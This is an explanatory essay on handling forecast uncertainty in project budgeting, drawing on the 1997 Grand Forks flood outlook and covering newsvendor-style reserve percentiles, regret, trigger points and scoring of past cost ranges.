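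The forecasters published no margin of error, but they could have worked one out from the record of earlier outlooks in the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*. In 11 years between 1980 and 1996, the river at East Grand Forks peaked from 9.2 feet below the higher outlook figure to 4.3 feet above it. The typical miss (the root mean square) was 4.5 feet, which gives a 95% range of about 9 feet either way if the misses follow a bell curve.

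However, the river peaked below the outlook in both of the misses of about 9 feet. It had risen more than 3 feet above the outlook only once in those 11 years. Silver put the chance of the water topping the levees at 35%. A bell curve with the same typical miss gives 33% for levees of 51 feet and 25% for levees of 52 feet, while counting past years gives 18% and 9%. Any of these would have been alarming, but 11 years is too short a record to choose between them. The record also contained no flood this large, so the forecasters had to guess how the river would behave above 48.8 feet, its highest level until then.

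Silver wrote that the forecasters kept quiet about the uncertainty because they feared losing the public's confidence. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, part of its review of the flood, found instead that staff had generally included verbal qualifications, but that many people read the two figures as a minimum and a maximum. In interviews quoted in Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues*, some officials treated 49 feet as exact, and others thought it could be wrong by anything from 1 to 6 feet.

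The 49-foot figure was close to a median, since the river had equalled or exceeded the outlook's higher figure in 6 of 12 years, including 1997. The outlook had no figure for above-normal rain and snow, so officials had a favourable case and a typical one, and many mistook the typical one for the worst. Forty-nine feet also sounded manageable because the cities had survived 48.8 feet in 1979.

### How much to hold in reserve

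The five-package programme has a median cost of $51 million and a 10% chance of costing more than $74 million. To choose a budget, the board should compare how much it loses for each dollar the budget falls short with how much it loses for each dollar left unspent.

Suppose an idle dollar costs 5 cents, because another service could have used it. A missing dollar costs 20 cents in delays and emergency borrowing, on top of the dollar itself. The board starts with a low budget and considers adding one dollar at a time. If *F* is the chance that the programme costs less than the current budget, then the next dollar has:

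- a chance *F* of sitting idle, which costs 5 cents
- a chance 1 − *F* of covering a shortfall, which saves 20 cents

The extra dollar is worth adding as long as 20 × (1 − F) is more than 5 × F. The two are equal when F is 20 ÷ (20 + 5), or 80%. The general rule is

percentile to fund = shortfall cost ÷ (shortfall cost + idle-money cost)

If a dollar of shortfall costs four times as much as a dollar left idle, the best budget is always the 80th percentile, because only the ratio of the two costs matters. For the programme, that is about $65 million, or a $14 million reserve on top of the median.

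Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy papers before knowing how many will sell. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* applies it to a gift shop that buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80 and clears any left over for $40. The shop misses out on $25 of profit for each ornament it is short and loses $15 on each one left over, so it should order enough to have at least a 62.5% chance of meeting demand. *Project Portfolio Selection* (Hu and Szmerekovsky, 2017) shows that setting the budget for a single project is the same kind of problem.

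The average results for three possible budgets are:

| Budget ($ million) | Average shortfall | Average left idle | Average loss at 20 and 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 65 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 1.2 |
| 74 | 1.1 | 21.9 | 1.3 |

The loss is smallest with a budget of $65 million and barely higher at $74 million, so the board doesn't need exact estimates of the two costs. But it should notice that the $51 million budget is clearly worse.

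These figures assume that the shared supplier does not fail. Allowing for its 20% chance of failure raises the 80th percentile to about $73 million. Paying for the backup supplier lowers it to about $68 million, including the cost of the backup. Protecting the programme against a bad outcome can therefore be cheaper than reserving enough money to cover one.

The project team should still plan to spend $51 million. The National Academies' *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (2005) observes that few projects return unspent contingency money, because project directors tend to regard it as theirs and spend it on improvements. If the board holds the $14 million itself, the team has to explain why it needs more.

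### Public rules for choosing a percentile

Some governments choose the percentile in advance. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025) normally sets a large state project's total budget at P85, minus the value of a list of cuts the project could make if costs rise. Australian federal funding rules, quoted in the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Annexure F*, require recipients to report both the P50 and the P90.

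The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, doesn't recommend one level for every programme. According to GAO's *Cost Contingency*, agencies commonly budget at the mean, and a level of 70% or 80% can suit a high-risk programme. The five-package programme's mean of $53.5 million is at about the 56th percentile, so a budget of that size has only slightly better than even odds of being enough.

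Turning the reserve rule around gives the cost ratio at which each percentile would be right:

| Percentile | Programme budget ($ million) | Cost of a missing dollar compared with an idle one |
|---|---|---|
| P50 | 51 | The same |
| P80 | 65 | 4 times |
| P85 | 69 | 5.7 times |
| P90 | 74 | 9 times |

A fixed percentile is easy to audit and stops each department from arguing for a level that suits it, but it is wrong for many projects. Running short of money halfway through a museum extension may only delay the opening, but it could be far more expensive for a hospital that has already closed its old wards.

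Budgeting each project separately at a high percentile also ties up too much money. GAO cites research finding that budgeting each programme at its 80th percentile can put the whole portfolio above its 95th. The effect is smaller with five packages. Each has a P80 of $13.6 million, for a total of $68 million, which is the programme's 84th percentile if the costs have a correlation of 0.5 and its 94th if they are unrelated. Hu and Szmerekovsky found that one shared budget lets an organisation take on more projects, which is another reason for the board to hold the reserve centrally.

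### Where the reserve rule fails

The rule treats every missing dollar as equally harmful, but a levee that is slightly too low can let the whole city flood. Officials in Grand Forks needed to compare the cost of better defences with the full loss from a flood. With $3.6 billion at stake, cutting the chance of failure by ten percentage points would have been worth about $360 million on average.

A percentile gives the chance of a shortfall but not its size, which matters to a company that would go bankrupt if it ran $20 million short. When the programme exceeds its 80th percentile of $65 million, it does so by $12 million on average, but another programme with the same 80th percentile could exceed it by $40 million. *Assessing Project Contingency Reserves with the Expected Cost Overrun Risk Measure* therefore recommends measuring the average cost beyond the baseline instead.

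Budgeting by percentile can also leave a risk unfunded. Suppose two unrelated contracts each have an 8% chance of costing an extra $10 million. The P90 of the extra cost is zero for each contract, so a department that funds each one to its P90 holds no reserve. But there is a 15% chance that at least one of them will cost the extra $10 million.

The rule also depends on reliable probabilities. If the true spread of costs is twice what the engineers think, their 80th percentile is actually about the 66th. When nobody trusts the probabilities, the board can compare choices by regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026), a study of stock ordering, evaluates ordering policies by their largest possible regret.

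For the programme, suppose the board knows only that the cost will be between $35 million and $74 million. A budget of *B* million dollars causes the most regret at one end or the other, when the board either has too much idle money or is too far short. The largest regret is as small as possible when the two are equal:

5 × (B − 35) = 20 × (74 − B)

This gives $66.2 million, which is 80% of the way from the best case to the worst. It is close to the earlier $65 million partly by luck, because this method uses only the best and worst cases. If the board used $111 million as its worst case, the result would be about $96 million.

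Finally, the newsvendor makes one decision and can't change it until the next day. Boards can often wait, which is valuable before a choice they can't reverse. Suppose the board wants to add an $8 million extension worth $10 million, but has only an even chance of being able to afford it. If it starts now and has to cancel, it loses $3 million, so starting now loses $0.5 million on average. Paying the builder $0.2 million to hold the price until the board knows whether it has the money gains $0.8 million on average. The best case can therefore shape the plan without the board spending savings it may never have.

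### Choosing a plan that works in all three cases

Besides the budget, the board can change how much work it starts and when. One way to compare plans is to write down each one's outcome in every case. In the table below, the third plan starts the fifth package a year late, which adds $1 million to its cost.

| Plan | Best case ($35 million) | Typical case ($51 million) | Worst case ($74 million) |
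|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside $51 million and start all five packages | All finished, $16 million left | All finished, nothing left | $23 million short, with work unfinished |
| Set aside $74 million and start all five packages | All finished, $39 million left | All finished, $23 million left | All finished, nothing left |
| Set aside $65 million, start four packages and decide on the fifth after a year | All finished, one late, $29 million left | All finished, one late, $13 million left | Four finished, $6 million left, fifth postponed |

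The first plan is best in the typical case but fails badly in the worst. The second always finishes the work, but it usually takes money from other services that the programme turns out not to need. The third isn't the best in any of the three cases, but its worst result is a postponement the board has already agreed to.

This makes the third plan a sensible choice if the packages are useful separately, as five clinics would be. If they are five sections of one bridge, finishing four achieves very little, and the board should either hold more money or choose a cheaper bridge. The table also leaves out likelihood. If the worst case had only a 1% chance, delaying a clinic every time to guard against it would probably be a mistake.

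### Trigger points

The third plan depends on the board postponing the fifth package when costs are high. By then, the team may have hired people for it and local politicians may have promised it. A trigger point makes the decision easier by setting out in advance what to watch, what level calls for action and what to do at that level.

| What to watch | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the final cost after a year | Above $65 million | Postpone the fifth package |
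| Forecast of the final cost after a year | Below $45 million | Release $15 million, or start the extension |
| The shared supplier's payments to its staff | One missed payday | Bring in the backup supplier |

A trigger has to leave enough time for the action it sets off. At Grand Forks, the forecast peak was still 50 to 50.5 feet at midday on 17 April. It rose to 51.5 to 52 feet that night, 53 feet the next morning and 54 feet the next evening. Each increase encouraged people to add "just one more foot" to the levees, as the National Weather Service put it, until it was too late to move workers and equipment to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods.

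A rule to fall back to higher ground once the forecast reached 52 feet would hardly have helped, because the forecast reached that level at 9:25 pm and the river did by 9:05 the next morning. A better trigger was available almost two weeks earlier. The 49-foot outlook assumed normal rain and snow, and a blizzard on 5 and 6 April brought more than that. The forecasters stopped mentioning the assumption but kept repeating the 49-foot figure for another week. A city that had written the assumption into its plan would have known 12 days before the levees failed that the figure was out of date.

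The choice of action also matters. The National Research Council contrasts Grand Forks, which tried to save every neighbourhood, with Fargo, which gave up certain streets to protect the rest of the city. Giving up streets is a painful decision, and officials can consider it more calmly before an emergency than during one.

Triggers can also go off by mistake, because a forecast moves up and down for minor reasons. If the board postpones the fifth package at $65 million and restarts it at $64 million, it could pay to stop and start the same work several times. If the restart level is $60 million instead, a small dip in the forecast would not restart the work.

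### Scoring past ranges

Reserves and triggers are only as reliable as the ranges they are based on, so an organisation should regularly compare its past ranges with actual costs. For each finished project, the analyst records the original range, the final cost, and whether the cost was below, inside or above the range.

Suppose that 12 of 20 outcomes fell inside their 80% ranges, when about 16 should have. To see whether this could be bad luck, the analyst calculates how often 20 well-calibrated ranges would contain 12 or fewer outcomes. The chance of exactly *k* is

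(number of ways to choose k of the 20) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(20 − k)

Adding this up for every *k* from 0 to 12 gives about 3%, as does BINOM.DIST(12, 20, 0.8, TRUE) in a spreadsheet. The ranges are therefore probably too narrow or in the wrong place. Fourteen out of 20 would be much weaker evidence, since chance would produce a result that low about 20% of the time. Three out of five would also be much weaker evidence, even though it is the same 60% as 12 out of 20, because chance would produce a result that low about 26% of the time.

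The calculation assumes the projects are unrelated. If all eight misses happened in a year when steel prices jumped, they are closer to one piece of bad luck than to eight.

The direction of the misses shows what to fix. If four costs came in above their ranges and four below, the ranges are too narrow, and making them about 1.5 times as wide would capture close to 80% of costs. If all eight came in above, the team is underestimating costs and should move its ranges up.

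An analyst could also get a perfect record by making every range enormous. The interval score discourages this by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the range, so a lower score is better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times how far the outcome falls outside the range. If a project costs $51 million, a range of $35 million to $74 million scores 39, and a range of $45 million to $60 million scores 15. If it costs $78 million, the wide range scores 79 and the narrow one 195. Averaged over many projects, the score rewards ranges that are as narrow as the uncertainty allows.

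In *State of Norwegian Projects*, Klakegg (2025) reports that 41% of 94 large Norwegian state projects cost less than their P50, and 74% cost less than their budget, which was roughly the P85. If the estimates had been perfectly calibrated and the projects unrelated, a share as low as 41% would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and a share as low as 74% less than 1% of the time. The second comparison makes the estimates look a little worse than they were, because the official budget is the P85 minus possible cuts, so slightly fewer than 85% of projects should fit within it.

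The estimates were therefore probably somewhat low, but the results are still good by the standards of public projects. Only about a quarter of the projects that Welde and Klakegg (2022) studied in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* exceeded their budgets, which they credit to better estimating methods combined with outside review.

### Judging a single bad result

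As with a cost outside the range, a final cost of $73 million wouldn't by itself show whether the analysts were wrong to call $51 million typical, because they gave a 14% chance of a cost above $70 million. Some board members will still say the analysts were wrong.

The result is still weak evidence against them. Suppose the analysts' record made the board 80% sure that their range was right, and that the alternative was a team that underestimates costs, for which the true chance of exceeding $70 million would be 30%. After a cost of $73 million, the board should be

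(0.8 × 0.14) ÷ (0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 65%

sure that the range was right. That is a good reason to look at the team's other projects, but not to throw out its methods. If the next two unrelated projects also came in that high, the figure would fall to about 29%.

The plan needs its own review, separate from the forecast's, because luck can make a sensible plan fail or a careless one succeed. In 2013, the outlook for Fargo gave a 50% chance that the river would rise above 40 feet, and the city built sandbag dikes. The river peaked several feet lower than forecast and didn't come close to most of them, according to MPR News' *Why was the Fargo flood forecast off by so much?* (2013). Someone who looked only at the dry sandbags might build fewer dikes the next year. To judge the decision fairly, a reviewer needs to know what officials had read about the chances, what the dikes cost and what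 they protected. The city should record all of this before the river peaks.
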